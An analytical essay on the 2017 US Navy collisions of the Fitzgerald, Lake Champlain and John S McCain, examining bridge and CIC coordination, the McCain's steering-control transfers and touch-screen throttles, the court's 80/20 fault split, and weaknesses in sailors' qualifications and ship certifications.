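On the bridge, the junior officer of the deck did speak up. According to the NTSB, before she advised slowing down, she went out to the starboard bridge wing and looked at the Crystal through the "big eyes", a large set of binoculars. She saw a second vessel behind it and urged the OOD to come and look, and the OOD did.

The Japan Transport Safety Board explains the OOD's refusal more fully than the Navy does, saying she worried that slowing down would confuse the ships around her. It also says she was preparing a report to the captain when the junior officer warned her. She never made that report. She told investigators she had considered turning right to pass behind both vessels, but decided against it because it would take the destroyer closer to land. The coast was 8.2 miles away, or about 25 minutes at 20 knots, so she had more room than her explanation suggests.

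David Larter, who wrote both Defense News pieces and once worked as a surface watch supervisor, argues that the OOD should have called the captain at this point. The captain's orders required her to call whenever she was in doubt, and two officers disagreeing about a ship ahead of them is a clear case of doubt. They could also have settled the disagreement in a few minutes by plotting the Crystal together.

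The Fitzgerald made the ten-degree turn that put it on a collision course. The deck log records the order at 01:22. The NTSB calculated that without the turn, the Fitzgerald would have passed about 1,000 yards ahead of the Crystal, a somewhat wider margin than the Japanese positions give. Its investigators never learned why the ship turned. The Japanese report attributes the turn to the planned route, while Larter suspects that the bridge was trying to avoid the Crystal and turned the wrong way. Nobody on the bridge or in the CIC checked how the turn would change the CPA.

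The junior officer came closer to forceful backup than anyone else on watch. She warned her superior, showed her the evidence and recommended a specific action, but the Navy's timeline shows no further challenge from her after the officer of the deck said no. The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* found that people on watch had several times noticed others' mistakes but failed to correct them forcefully or make their concerns known.

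### The Lake Champlain collision

On 9 May 2017, about five weeks before the Fitzgerald's collision, the cruiser USS Lake Champlain hit a fishing boat that the ship's radar, AIS and lookouts had all detected. The cruiser was escorting an aircraft carrier in the Sea of Japan on a clear, fairly calm day. The captain had flown to the carrier for a meeting, and the executive officer was in her stateroom.

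The boat, the South Korean Nam Yang 502, had held a constant course and speed for over an hour. According to the US Navy's review, the cruiser and the carrier had matched their tracks of it over a data link. The review also says that the boat's GPS was not working properly, which casts some doubt on the position it was broadcasting. At 11:45, while keeping its place near the carrier, the cruiser reversed course in front of the boat. The officer of the deck delayed, ordered a hard right turn at 11:50, and then changed the order to a hard left. The boat hit the cruiser's port side at 11:51. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

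Navy Times' *Navy cites another failure of the basics in Lake Champlain collision* (2017) quotes a separate Navy report, which found that the cruiser had no radar track on the boat for the last 16 minutes before the collision and that better tuning might have prevented this. The crew therefore lost the track at about 11:35, ten minutes before the turn. But the boat was not maneuvering, so a sailor with a maneuvering board could have extended its old plot by ten minutes and seen that the cruiser was about to turn in front of it.

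Shortly before the USS Lake Champlain collision, two junior radar operators took over from four more senior ones who were going to eat. During such a handover, a crew can easily forget a contact that has dropped off the screen. Sailors on the bridge and in the combat information center also failed to communicate properly or tell the executive officer what was happening (Hlavac, 2017, *Navy blames poor training, leadership for USS Lake Champlain collision*).

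The case is better evidence than the Fitzgerald collision that a crew can detect a vessel and still run into it. To avoid the boat, someone had to connect what the lookouts and radar operators had found with the turn the bridge was planning. But the case is an imperfect test of communication, because the radar track was missing when the crew most needed it.

### The same failure in all four accidents

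The review team found poor coordination between the bridge and the CIC, and substandard work inside the CIC, in all four of the 2017 accidents. These were the three collisions and the January grounding of the cruiser USS Antietam, which damaged its propellers on the bottom of Tokyo Bay. CIC watchstanders did not work out maneuvering boards or recommend maneuvers to the bridge. Nobody on the four bridges asked the CIC to confirm where nearby ships were, how close they would pass or whether a planned maneuver was safe.

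The pattern makes it hard to explain the lack of communication between the Fitzgerald's combat information center (CIC) and bridge only by faulty radar or the bad relationship between two officers. The problem was also old. Federation of American Scientists' *Findings of the MIB* reproduces notes from an inquiry into an earlier mishap involving a cruiser operating close to an aircraft carrier. The inquiry concluded that a more experienced officer of the deck might have demanded better support from the CIC, and that a more experienced tactical action officer would have made sure the bridge received it.

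These cases can't show how much poor coordination raises the risk of a collision, because all of them are accidents. Admiral Davidson, who led the Comprehensive Review, told a Senate hearing in February 2019 that "280-odd other ships weren't having collisions" (Schogol, 2019, *Navy dropping charges against USS Fitzgerald's former CO and tactical action officer*). If the CICs on those ships were just as quiet, silence between the two teams is common and usually harmless, but if they talked to their bridges regularly, silence looks much more important as a cause.

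### The cases against the CIC's officers

Fort wrote that Combs and her CIC team "failed as completely as the OOD and her watchteam", and he called five people in the CIC derelict, including Combs and Woodley. The four main causes he identified were the OOD's poor seamanship, both teams' failure to use the people and equipment available to them, the captain's abdication of responsibility for safe navigation, and poor seamanship by the Crystal's second officer.

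The Navy gave Combs, Woodley and the captain, Commander Bryce Benson, administrative punishments soon after the collision. It later charged Combs and Woodley with dereliction of duty, hazarding a vessel and negligent homicide. At their preliminary hearing in May 2018, prosecutors argued that the two had put up with a cluttered radar display and never tried to get it fixed. They also said that the bridge's silence in such busy waters should have alarmed Combs.

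Defense lawyers answered that the equipment was degraded and the crew exhausted. Their witnesses said engineers set the radar's pulse length in a separate room, so sailors in the CIC would not have known it was wrong. The lawyers also challenged Fort's report, which contained only summaries of his interviews. Fort confirmed that he had not asked the sailors to check the summaries. He said about half a dozen of Woodley's shipmates had criticized Woodley's performance, while four defense witnesses described Woodley as professional and attentive.

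The defense had a good explanation for the CIC's empty radar picture but a weaker one for why the CIC didn't call the bridge, since a call did not require a working radar. Lieutenant Commander Furqan, who praised Combs as accomplished and effective, acknowledged that the lack of contact was surprising.

The hearing officer advised against court-martialing either Combs or Woodley, according to Navy Times. Admiral James Caldwell, who oversaw discipline for both collisions, dropped all the charges against Woodley and the homicide charge against Combs, but sent her to a general court-martial on the other two charges, USNI News reported. The officer of the deck had already pleaded guilty in May to dereliction of duty, and received a letter of reprimand and a loss of pay.

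Combs never stood trial. In April 2019 the Navy announced, without giving a reason, that its secretary, Richard Spencer, would dismiss the charges against her and Benson and send each a letter of censure. Navy Times later wrote that the cases had failed because of allegations of unlawful command influence, that is, claims that senior leaders had said or done things that made a fair trial impossible. The defense cited, for example, a commentary about who was to blame that the Navy's official social media accounts had shared while both officers were awaiting trial, according to Navy Times' *Mystery Navy tweeter unmasked in court filings alleging unlawful command influence*.

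In January 2020 a board of inquiry voted 3-0 that there was no basis for removing Combs from the Navy. Her lawyer said this confirmed that she had committed no offense and had not caused the collision. But the board also found her performance shortly before the collision substandard. She left the Navy after 11 years with an honorable discharge. No court decided whether the CIC's failure to help the bridge was a crime, so the legal outcome is weak evidence of how much that failure contributed to the collision.

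### Could the OOD have prevented it alone?

Bryan McGrath, a defense analyst who had commanded a similar destroyer, wrote the commentary that the Navy shared. He had already made the case against the OOD in *What We Learned From the Navy's Collision Inquiries*, an article published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, just after the Navy released its findings in 2017. He acknowledges there that the CIC's silence and the radar problems contributed, but argues that there would have been no collision if the OOD had done what she knew to be right.

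He is almost certainly correct, since slowing at 01:22 would have let the Crystal cross safely ahead. The NTSB also treated the CIC's part as secondary, listing poor communication between the two teams as a contributing factor rather than the probable cause.

The CIC still mattered, because a second team is there to catch the OOD's mistakes. If the CIC had reported at 01:15 that the Crystal was on a dangerous course, the OOD would have had good reason to doubt the plot she made two minutes later. She might still have ignored the report, since she distrusted Woodley and went on to reject a warning from the officer beside her. So correct action by the CIC would have made the collision less likely but, unlike correct action by the OOD, might not have prevented it.

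### How much protection a second team gives

A second team helps only if it notices what the first one misses and can get the first one to act. A simple formula shows how these two conditions combine:

$$P(\text{no action}) = p \,(1 - s\,c)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the bridge misses a dangerous ship, $s$ is the chance that the CIC notices a ship the bridge has missed, and $c$ is the chance that the OOD receives the CIC's warning and acts on it.

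As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that each team misses one dangerous ship in ten, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the OOD always receives and acts on the CIC's warnings. Then $s$ is 0.9, $c$ is 1, and both safeguards fail once in a hundred times. If half of the bridge's misses come from a problem that also affects the CIC, such as a shared radar, $s$ falls to about 0.45 and both fail between five and six times in a hundred. If the CIC never calls the bridge, $c$ is zero and the ship is no safer than it would be with the bridge team alone, however good the CIC's sensors are.

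The Fitzgerald's bridge and combat information center (CIC) relied partly on different radars. The bridge's SPS-73 held almost 200 contacts, while the CIC's SPS-67 showed only a handful. The bridge's count was probably too high, since the Crystal was tracking 25 to 30 ships and 200 is the SPS-73's limit. The CIC's count was clearly too low. Comparing the two counts would have revealed a problem even to someone who did not know how to tune either radar.

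The two teams shared several habits. Neither kept the plots the captain had ordered, both put up with bad radar pictures, and each carried on without hearing from the other. A backup team with the same training and low standards is likely to make many of the same mistakes, even with different equipment.

A veteran of several CICs, writing on taxlaw4all, noticed that diagrams of the Fitzgerald's bridge showed no phone talker, a sailor who passes information between the bridge, the CIC and the lookouts. He assumed that the Navy had cut the position to save manpower. If he is right, the cut left communication between the teams to two officers who did not get along professionally.

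Giving both teams the same display would make differences easier to spot, but it would only partly solve this, because if the CIC copies the bridge's picture, it also copies the bridge's mistakes. The teams need to make their own plots first and then compare them, preferably on a schedule, so that nobody has to suspect a problem before checking. The Fitzgerald's CIC already recorded the ship's position every 15 minutes. If it had also compared contacts with the bridge each time, the two teams would have had 14 chances between 22:00 and 01:15 to notice that they were seeing different ships.

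## The McCain's steering and throttle controls

The McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, and his executive officer were among the fifteen people on the bridge when the ship hit the Alnic MC. Yet for more than two minutes, none of the supervisors realized that the station next to the helmsman's had control of the rudder. For over a minute, nobody understood that the starboard propeller was driving the ship much harder than the port one. The NTSB found that the crew could have steered the ship at any point, but they had lost track of which station controlled the steering.

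### How the controls worked

The McCain's computerized controls were part of the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), which a federal appeals court describes in its opinion *In the Matter of Energetic Tank, Inc* (Justia, 2024). The system has several control stations, each with a touch screen and physical buttons. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, sit side by side on the bridge with a steering wheel between them. The only other wheel is at aft steering, a backup station near the stern.

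The crew could steer in three modes. In automatic control, an autopilot held the course. In computer-assisted manual, the normal mode for hand steering, a sailor steered with the computer's help. Backup manual switched off some of the computer's features and gave the sailor a more direct connection to the rudders.

The modes also differ in how steering moves from one station to another. Normally, the sailors at both stations have to agree to the transfer. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any other station can take control at any time from a drop-down menu. The helmsman does not have to do anything and may not know that it has happened.

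Each station also has a button marked "Emergency Override to Manual", which sailors call the Big Red Button. Pressing it transfers steering to that station, whichever station had it before. Sanchez and others on the McCain believed it sent control to aft steering instead.

The McCain has two propeller shafts, and a sailor can control their throttles separately or link them, which the Navy calls ganging. With the throttles ganged, one adjustment changes the speed of both shafts. Otherwise the sailor has to adjust each throttle separately, and moving throttle control to another station takes two transfers.

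### Why the captain chose backup manual

Sanchez ordered the crew to switch from autopilot to backup manual mode at 04:36. Written guidance favored the computer-assisted mode, but crews on the McCain and similar ships often used backup manual, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). Sanchez told investigators that backup manual linked the console more directly to the steering, and that "we were more comfortable in that configuration". Other captains had told him they also preferred it in some situations.

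He did not tell them that system faults had influenced his decision, although the system had set off alarms for several minor faults in the days before. The appeals court's account on Justia emphasizes the faults more. The computers had crashed several times, Sanchez had complained to technicians ashore, and backup manual was his preferred "workaround". One technician was due to meet the ship in Singapore to repair the system.

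Both explanations could be true, since a captain whose computers keep crashing has good reason to feel more comfortable without them. But the court found that neither he nor his crew understood how the mode affected control of the steering, so he didn't know he was giving up the two-person transfer.

### Tracking ships on the way into the strait

The radar team switched off the SPS-67's automatic tracking at almost the same moment as the bridge stopped using the autopilot. The US Navy gives no reason. The Navy states in its narrative that all the navigation equipment was working properly, but its timeline includes a log entry from just after midnight that one surface-search radar was out of service. The radar team was using the SPS-67 at 04:36, so the radar out of service was presumably a different one.

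The McCain's crew detected the Alnic early, picking it up on radar at about 04:54, 26 minutes before the trouble with the steering. It was nearly ahead and within 8 nautical miles, in the middle of a group of three other ships. But the watchstanders did not discuss how they would maneuver around the group.

The crew was also in a hurry because earlier turns to avoid traffic had put the McCain behind schedule. At 05:00 the navigator recommended speeding up to 18 knots, and by 05:14 the ship was making 20. It overtook several vessels near the entrance to the strait, one of them at only about 600 yards. By about 05:20 the AIS display was too cluttered to help, so the crew had lost an easy way to check the other ships' courses and speeds just as the McCain was passing close to them.

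Better tracking would not have stopped a sailor from transferring steering control by mistake, but it might have led the bridge team to plan a wider pass, which would have given the crew more time to correct the mistake. The McCain eventually moved toward the tanker's path at about 5 yards per second. If it had been a nautical mile to one side instead of a few hundred yards, the same turn would have taken about five minutes longer to bring it in front of the tanker, though the lane may not have had room for that much distance between the ships.

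### The order to split steering from speed

At 05:18 the McCain turned to 230 degrees. The helmsman was holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder to stay on course against the current while also working the throttles. Sanchez saw that he was struggling and ordered that the lee helmsman take over the throttles while the helmsman kept steering. Nobody had discussed this change at the navigation briefing the previous afternoon.

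The order came at about 05:19 according to the US Navy and at about 05:20:30 according to the court record. In both accounts, steering moved to the lee helm at 05:20:39, so the sailors either took more than a minute to carry out the order or made the mistake within seconds.

The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm probably took control of steering unintentionally while trying to take the throttles. At 05:20:47 the lee helm also took control of the port throttle, but the starboard throttle stayed with the helm because the two were not ganged. Each station now controlled half of the engine power, and the helmsman's wheel had no effect.

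The transfer also moved the rudders to the center. The ship had needed a little right rudder to go straight, so without it the McCain began to turn left, toward the tanker.

### Three minutes with the wrong station steering

At 05:21:00 the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The conning officer ordered him to switch to the standby steering units, and he had done so for both rudders by 05:21:15. This made no difference because the original units were not faulty. The crew announced the loss of steering over the loudspeakers and called sailors to aft steering. Microphones on the Alnic's bridge picked up the announcement. The first sailor reached aft steering at 05:21:55. The ship had no complete list of who should go there.

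At 05:22:04, control of the starboard throttle passed to the lee helm station, which already had the port throttle. A second later, Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman reduced the port shaft from 87 to 44 revolutions per minute but left the starboard shaft at 87. The starboard propeller was now pushing harder than the port one, so the ship turned left faster.

The US Navy's timeline gives enough figures to follow the turn:

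| Time | Course | Speed over ground | Turn to the left, per second | Shaft orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21:00 | 228.7° | 18.6 knots | 0.26° | Both at 87 rpm |
| 05:22:00 | 216.3° | 18.4 knots | about 0.2° | Both at 87 rpm |
| 05:22:40 | 204.4° | 16.6 knots | 0.41° | Port 44, starboard 87 |
| 05:23:06 | 192° | 15.6 knots | about 0.5° | Port 32, starboard 87 |
| 05:23:24 | 182.8° | 13.8 knots | 0.54° | Just matched, for 5 knots |
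| 05:23:44 | 177° | 11.8 knots | 0.04° | Both for 5 knots |

The McCain turned about 53 degrees, about three quarters of it after the order to slow down. At 05:22:45 the executive officer noticed that the ship was not slowing as expected and told Sanchez, who ordered 5 knots. The lee helmsman again slowed only the port shaft.

The positions show how little time was left. At 05:21:00 the Alnic was 582 yards from the McCain, about 530 yards of it sideways across the lane. By 05:23:00, when the conning officer ordered right rudder, the sideways gap was about 270 yards and the McCain was ahead of the tanker, heading 35 degrees across its course at 15.8 knots. At that angle and speed, it was closing the gap at about 5.1 yards per second:

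$$\text{time to reach the tanker's path} \approx \frac{270}{5.1} \approx 53 \text{ seconds}$$

The ships collided 58 seconds later.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the crew had left both shafts at full speed and the ship had kept drifting left at its original rate. It would have reached the tanker's path at about 05:23:40 and crossed ahead of it, with perhaps 200 yards to spare. Slowing down was a sensible order, but with unmatched shafts it sharpened the turn and kept the McCain in front of the tanker for longer. (This ignores other ships nearby, and assumes that the turn would not have sped up by itself.)

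### The last minute

At 05:23:01, a sailor at aft steering took control of the rudders in backup manual mode. The helmsman took it back at 05:23:16. The crew matched the throttles at 05:23:24, and aft steering took control again at 05:23:27.

The sailor there had not checked his console's rudder order before taking over. It was set to 33 degrees left, so the rudders swung the wrong way. The ship's course changed by only about six degrees between 05:23:24 and 05:23:44, which suggests that the mistake did more harm by delaying the turn away than by adding to the turn left. The NTSB also found that it delayed the attempt to turn away, according to the list of findings reprinted in PassageMaker.

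By 05:23:44, 15 degrees of right rudder had almost stopped the swing to the left. Sanchez later testified that he knew by then that the ships would collide and hoped to lessen the impact. The tanker's bow struck at 05:23:58.

### Where the Navy's accounts disagree

The US Navy's timeline lists four transfers of steering but labels the last one the fifth: to the lee helm at 05:20:39, to aft steering at 05:23:01, to the helm at 05:23:16 and back to aft steering at 05:23:27. Either the Navy left one out or it miscounted. If it left one out, the missing transfer most likely happened in the gap of more than two minutes after the first, when several sailors were trying to get the steering back.

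According to the narrative in the same report, the starboard shaft kept running at its 20-knot setting for 68 seconds after the lee helmsman slowed the port one. In the timeline, the mismatch lasted 77 seconds, from 05:22:07 to 05:23:24. The nine-second difference does not change the explanation, since either period covers most of the sharp turn.

The Navy made a more revealing mistake about the captain's order, though it had two months to reconstruct these events. According to the report's narrative, he wanted only speed control moved to the lee helm. But in one of the findings, the Navy criticizes supervisors for not ordering *steering* moved there, "as would have been appropriate" to carry out his order.

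### The button that could have ended it

The first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering was to press the emergency override button at the bridge console. The NTSB found that if the crew had done this when the helmsman first reported the problem, they would have regained control of the steering and likely avoided the collision.

The helmsman did not press the button because he thought it would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck told him to go on to the next step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual and the button was unnecessary. But the steering had gone into computer-assisted mode when the lee helm took over, so she was wrong about both the mode and the station.

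According to the appeals court's account on Justia, sailors on the bridge and at aft steering pressed the button in the confusion that followed. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding if they pressed it later. Each sailor thought he was sending control aft but was actually taking it for his own station, so steering "ping-ponged around the ship", as the trial judge put it. The sailors could keep undoing each other's work without realizing it.

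The crew could also have stopped the ship. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy 80% Responsible for 2017 Collision, Tanker Owner to Pay $45M* (2022), the judge noted that the touch screen had an All Stop button in plain sight and that the crew had about three minutes to use it. A destroyer can stop much faster than a loaded tanker. The crew could have pressed All Stop without knowing which station was steering, although the captain would have had to accept sitting still in a busy shipping lane.

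### Knowledge, oversight and design

The US Navy's public report attributes the collision to a crew who poorly understood the steering and propulsion system, lost track of what the ship was doing, and did not follow the rules of the road. Neither the bridge watchstanders nor the senior officer responsible for their training standards knew how to transfer control between stations. Several of the watchstanders who handled the steering were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had different controls.

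The Navy also criticized Sanchez's decisions. His navigator, operations officer and executive officer had all recommended setting the sea and anchor detail, the full team for narrow waters, before the ship entered the strait, but he planned to set it at 06:00. The detail would have put a specially qualified helmsman and lee helmsman at the console. The Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely if he had set it earlier. This is persuasive because the detail would have replaced the people who made the fatal mistakes.

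In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB named the Navy's weak oversight as the probable cause and found that it had led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The NTSB also found that the watchstanders were acutely fatigued, particularly the lee helmsman. It listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor and found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

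ProPublica gives the design the most blame. Its journalists built a 3D model of the two bridge stations from the Navy's technical manual and dozens of photographs and videos, and interviewed a former Navy technician and a McCain watchstander about what the screens would have shown. They concluded that a sailor could easily miss which station was steering or whether the throttles were ganged. They also found that the technical manual did not fully explain how to split steering and throttles between stations in backup manual mode, and did not mention the on-screen button that gangs the shafts. They wondered "how any amount of training could have been adequate".

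That goes too far. A sailor who knew what the override button did could have recovered the steering by pressing it once, and two or three minutes of training could have taught that. ProPublica's model also involved some guesswork, because the consoles and software varied from ship to ship. But it makes a strong case against blaming the sailors for what they didn't know, since they could not have learned about ganging from a manual that left it out. The variation also fits a finding of the US Navy's Comprehensive Review that the Navy had poor control over how it configured its bridge navigation systems.

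The explanations are mostly compatible. The design made it easy to transfer steering control to another console by accident and hard to see that the propeller shafts were running at different speeds, and the crew did not know enough to recover. The Navy was responsible for both the design and the crew's lack of knowledge, since it chose the system, wrote the manuals and certified the ship. The NTSB's explanation is therefore the most complete, and it supports more remedies. Replacing the captain or retraining one crew would have left other destroyers with the same consoles and the same gaps in their manuals.

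It is harder to say how much each factor mattered. The design is the likelier explanation for the throttle error, because the lee helmsman made the same mistake twice with several officers nearby, and they took more than a minute to correct it. Knowledge matters more for the steering, because the crew noticed something was wrong but misunderstood how to fix it. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a lesson written for sailors, uses the McCain to warn about confusion over "who had control of what".

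### Why the NTSB recommended more computer assistance

Although the accident involved a computerized control system, the NTSB recommended that the Navy give destroyers with the IBNS permanent guidance to steer in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

Its main reason was that backup manual removed the two-person transfer. In computer-assisted mode, the lee helmsman could not have taken the steering unless the helmsman had also released it from the helm station. The helmsman would then have known where the steering had gone or, more likely, would have refused and asked what was happening. The ship was operating normally, with no emergency that justified losing this check.

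The exception for emergencies also makes sense, because if the helm station fails, a sailor at another station has to be able to take over without waiting for approval from the helm station.

Sanchez's experience suggests that, if the computers really do crash, telling captains to rely on them replaces one danger with another. The NTSB would presumably answer that the Navy should repair the computers, and that a crew can still switch to backup manual when they fail. But captains will follow the guidance willingly only if the system is reliable. The recommendation also would not have fixed the problem with the throttles. The NTSB's separate recommendations on them imply that a crew can leave them unganged in either mode. The agency asked for instructions on ganging in the technical manuals, and for sailors to demonstrate that they could transfer both steering and throttles before they qualified.

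### How the court divided the blame

The Alnic's owner, Energetic Tank, went to court in New York in 2018 to avoid or limit its liability. It argued that the collision was entirely the McCain's fault, while the US government put 70 percent of the blame on the tanker. After a five-day trial, Judge Paul Crotty ruled in June 2022 that the McCain was 80 percent at fault and the Alnic 20 percent. According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, he applied Singapore law, which divides liability by how serious each ship's faults were and how much they contributed to the damage.

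The McCain got most of the blame for creating the danger. Crotty called the IBNS "new, glitchy, and unwieldy", but found that the crew's misuse of the steering and throttles was entirely preventable. JURIST's *US judge orders tanker company to pay almost $44.6M* (2022) quotes him blaming the crew's "unfamiliarity" with the procedures. He did not treat the bad design as an excuse, which is unsurprising because the Navy was also responsible for the design.

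The tanker's crew also made serious mistakes. Only three people were on its bridge, though company rules required five in the strait, and the lookout was also the helmsman. They had left the ship on autopilot, against the same rules. A radar alarm warned them of the McCain at 05:22:43, and they silenced it 15 seconds later without changing course or speed. The master did not slow the engine until 05:23:44. The engine ran for another 42 seconds after the collision, and the autopilot steered for the old course while the two ships were still stuck together, which widened the hole in the McCain. Crew members later falsified the tanker's logs.

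The court and the NTSB disagree about the Alnic. Crotty found that its short-staffed bridge was a cause of the collision. According to the findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB thought extra people would probably not have changed the outcome, and that the master could not reasonably have recognized the emergency in time to avoid the destroyer. The NTSB is more convincing on whether the tanker could have avoided the collision, since the McCain looked as if it might still pass safely until the last minute or so. But the court also had to consider how much damage each ship caused, and the tanker's crew could certainly have reduced the damage by slowing earlier and stopping the engine at once.

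The division of fault led to an odd result, in which the party with most of the blame received most of the money. The McCain's agreed damages were $185 million and the Alnic's only $442,445. Justia's *Energetic Tank, Inc. v. Unknown Defendant* (2022) sets out how the court offset them:

$$0.20 \times \$185{,}000{,}000 - 0.80 \times \$442{,}445 = \$36{,}646{,}044$$

The June ruling put the amount owed at almost $44.6 million, including interest. The appeals court upheld the 80/20 split in July 2024. On 5 May 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the owner's case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Energetic Tank, Inc. v. United States*. The owner's petition concerned the government's immunity from certain claims, so the division of fault stands.

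### The return to physical throttles

The NTSB found that the touch screen gave the lee helmsman no way to feel that the two throttles were at different settings. With a pair of levers, he would have felt the difference, and anyone standing behind him could have seen it. In Navy surveys, sailors overwhelmingly preferred physical controls to touch screens.

Before the collisions, the Navy had planned to phase out physical controls, but it changed its plans after the Comprehensive Review. *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* (Schogol, 2019) reported that the Navy planned to start fitting levers to destroyers that had the IBNS in the summer of 2020, beginning with the USS Ramage. The levers would work alongside the touch screens, and a lock would let sailors join the two mechanically.

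Public reporting does not make clear how many destroyers have the new throttles in 2026. The 2019 announcement gave a starting date and a first ship, but it does not show that the Navy has finished the work or kept to its schedule. The levers also address only part of what went wrong on the McCain. They make mismatched shafts easy to see, but sailors still need to know which station is steering and how to take control back.

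## Qualified crews that were not proficient

Each sailor at the McCain's controls held a qualification, the Navy's formal approval of a person for a watch station. The McCain and the other three Navy ships in the 2017 accidents had also passed their navigation certifications, the formal approval of a ship for a task. These approvals did not guarantee proficiency, the ability to do the work, because they did not cover much of what the crews later got wrong.

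### How a sailor qualifies

A sailor qualifies for a watch station by completing a list of requirements called the Personnel Qualification Standards. According to the US Navy's Comprehensive Review, the list covers basic knowledge, the station's equipment, and tasks the sailor has to perform, such as mooring to a buoy. Qualified shipmates teach much of this on watch and sign off on each item. The captain can adapt the list to the ship and its equipment.

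An officer of the deck (OOD) must meet more requirements, according to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The officer must first qualify for several other stations, including conning officer and CIC watch officer. The officer must also stand at least 11 watches under instruction and take part in nine special operations, such as taking on supplies from another ship at sea. The captain then decides whether the officer is ready.

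Those signatures show that a sailor once performed each task well enough to satisfy someone on board, but not how well the sailor would do it in heavy traffic or a year later. The Comprehensive Review found that the Navy had no standard for how much time officers should spend on watch or what they should do there. The Navy also didn't count officers' days at sea.

The Navy set minimum flying and training requirements for its pilots but had no comparable minimum for OODs. Most pilots had to fly at least 100 hours a year, including at least 40 in every six months (Cunha and Dearth, 2019, *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*). Pilots also had to repeat their crew teamwork training every year, including a simulator test.

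### The sailors from the Antietam

Three of the people on the McCain's bridge were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam: the junior officer of the deck, the boatswain's mate of the watch and the lee helmsman. The Antietam was under repair, and the Navy had sent them to the McCain to get time at sea toward their qualifications. But the McCain's records for the junior officer and the boatswain's mate dated their qualifications to the day they arrived, and neither did anything to requalify on the new ship.

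*HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post by Soule that collects facts from the Navy and NTSB reports, gives the dates. The boatswain's mate arrived on 21 May 2017 and had not yet used the McCain's bridge equipment at sea when the captain signed his qualification card that day. The lee helmsman arrived five days later and qualified after about a month.

The lee helmsman's case is more worrying. The boatswain's mate had skipped the qualification process, which a rule against same-day signatures would have prevented. The lee helmsman completed it, but the McCain's version of the standards did not require anyone to show that they could transfer steering and engine control between bridge stations, the task that went wrong before the collision.

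Some of the McCain's own crew, like the borrowed sailors, were poorly prepared. One of them, the helmsman, had enlisted in February 2017 and had been qualified for seven weeks, yet he misunderstood the override button. The officer of the deck had qualified three weeks before the collision. The conning officer had received his commission in June, joined the ship a week later, and had not attended the Navy's basic course for new officers. The US Navy later said that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and executive officer, had the right training to operate the console in a steering emergency.

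The people in charge of training knew too little about the controls to keep the qualification program rigorous, according to a Navy finding quoted by Connecticut Public (2017). This is the basic weakness of learning on the job. If the person who signs a sailor's qualification card doesn't understand the controls, the captain can learn very little from the signature about the sailor's skill, and the sailor may go on to sign other people's cards.

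The McCain's permanent crew had faced a similar problem when the Navy replaced the ship's steering system. Three months before the work began, the ship received an assessment of how the change would affect staffing and training. The assessment left out training for the enlisted sailors who stand watch at the helm, and it was vague about who would have to requalify. The Comprehensive Review compares this with a notice to a submarine about to get new equipment. The notice states that installation "invalidates the following watchstander qualifications", lists them, and sets out a plan for earning them back.

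A similar rule on surface ships would have covered the McCain's own crew when the new system arrived. The sailors on temporary loan from the Antietam needed a second rule, for people who change ships. The review team found no formal policy for requalifying such sailors.

### What a navigation certification tested

After major repairs, a ship had to pass two tests of its crew's navigation. First, staff from the command directly above the ship rode along to check that it was safe for basic operations. The Afloat Training Group, which trains and assesses crews for the surface fleet, then inspected the equipment, drilled the crew and graded a final exercise, which for navigation included anchoring at a precise spot. A separate seamanship certification covered tasks such as recovering someone who had fallen overboard.

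The first test was a checklist of yes-or-no questions that covered only restricted waters and low visibility. The assessors did not have to watch a bridge team work without the captain and executive officer. The Fitzgerald collided in coastal waters on a clear night, with both officers off the bridge.

The final exercise had larger gaps. It did not test whether a crew could track and avoid other ships, use radar effectively, or respond to a failure of the bridge equipment. A bridge team could pass even if it didn't work well with the CIC or an officer couldn't use a maneuvering board. The Fitzgerald's watch team could therefore have passed with the same habits that led to the ship's collision.

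Crews could not fill these gaps by training in the simulators ashore. The simulators had no CIC, so the bridge and CIC teams could not practice together. They also did not reproduce the fleet's various steering and throttle systems, so a crew like the McCain's could not rehearse a loss of steering there. The required simulator courses were for officers, and the enlisted sailors who would stand watch with them did not have to attend.

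Adding more subjects to the exercise would not have been enough. The Antietam ran aground while trying to anchor in January 2017, after passing a certification that included precision anchoring. During the Fitzgerald's navigation assessment in February 2017, assessors noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations in their comments on most of the individual exercises, but their summary did not mention the pattern. Four months later, the bridge and the CIC went a whole watch without discussing the ships around them.

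Crews also had little time to train. Destroyers from Yokosuka took the first test on the first day of sea trials and the final one at the end of the same trip. Three of the four ships in the 2017 accidents had recently finished major maintenance and received shortened navigation training.

### Sailing with expired certifications

Ships must also earn and renew certifications in particular kinds of operations, such as air defense and surface warfare. In September 2017 John Pendleton, a director at GAO, told the Senate that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, compared with 7 percent in January 2015 (Pendleton, 2017, *Navy Readiness*). More than two-thirds of those had been expired for at least five months. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea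 warfare.

The ships' schedules explain much of the rise. Planned schedules for cruisers and destroyers based in the United States set aside 26 percent of the time for training, while those for ships based in Japan set aside none. Crews in Japan trained while at sea or in the gaps between trips, which Navy personnel called "train on the margins". The Defense Department told GAO in 2015 that it had drawn up better schedules, but in August 2017 the Pacific Fleet was still reviewing the ones for the ships in Japan. Those ships spent an average of 162 days at sea in 2016, up from 116 in 2015.

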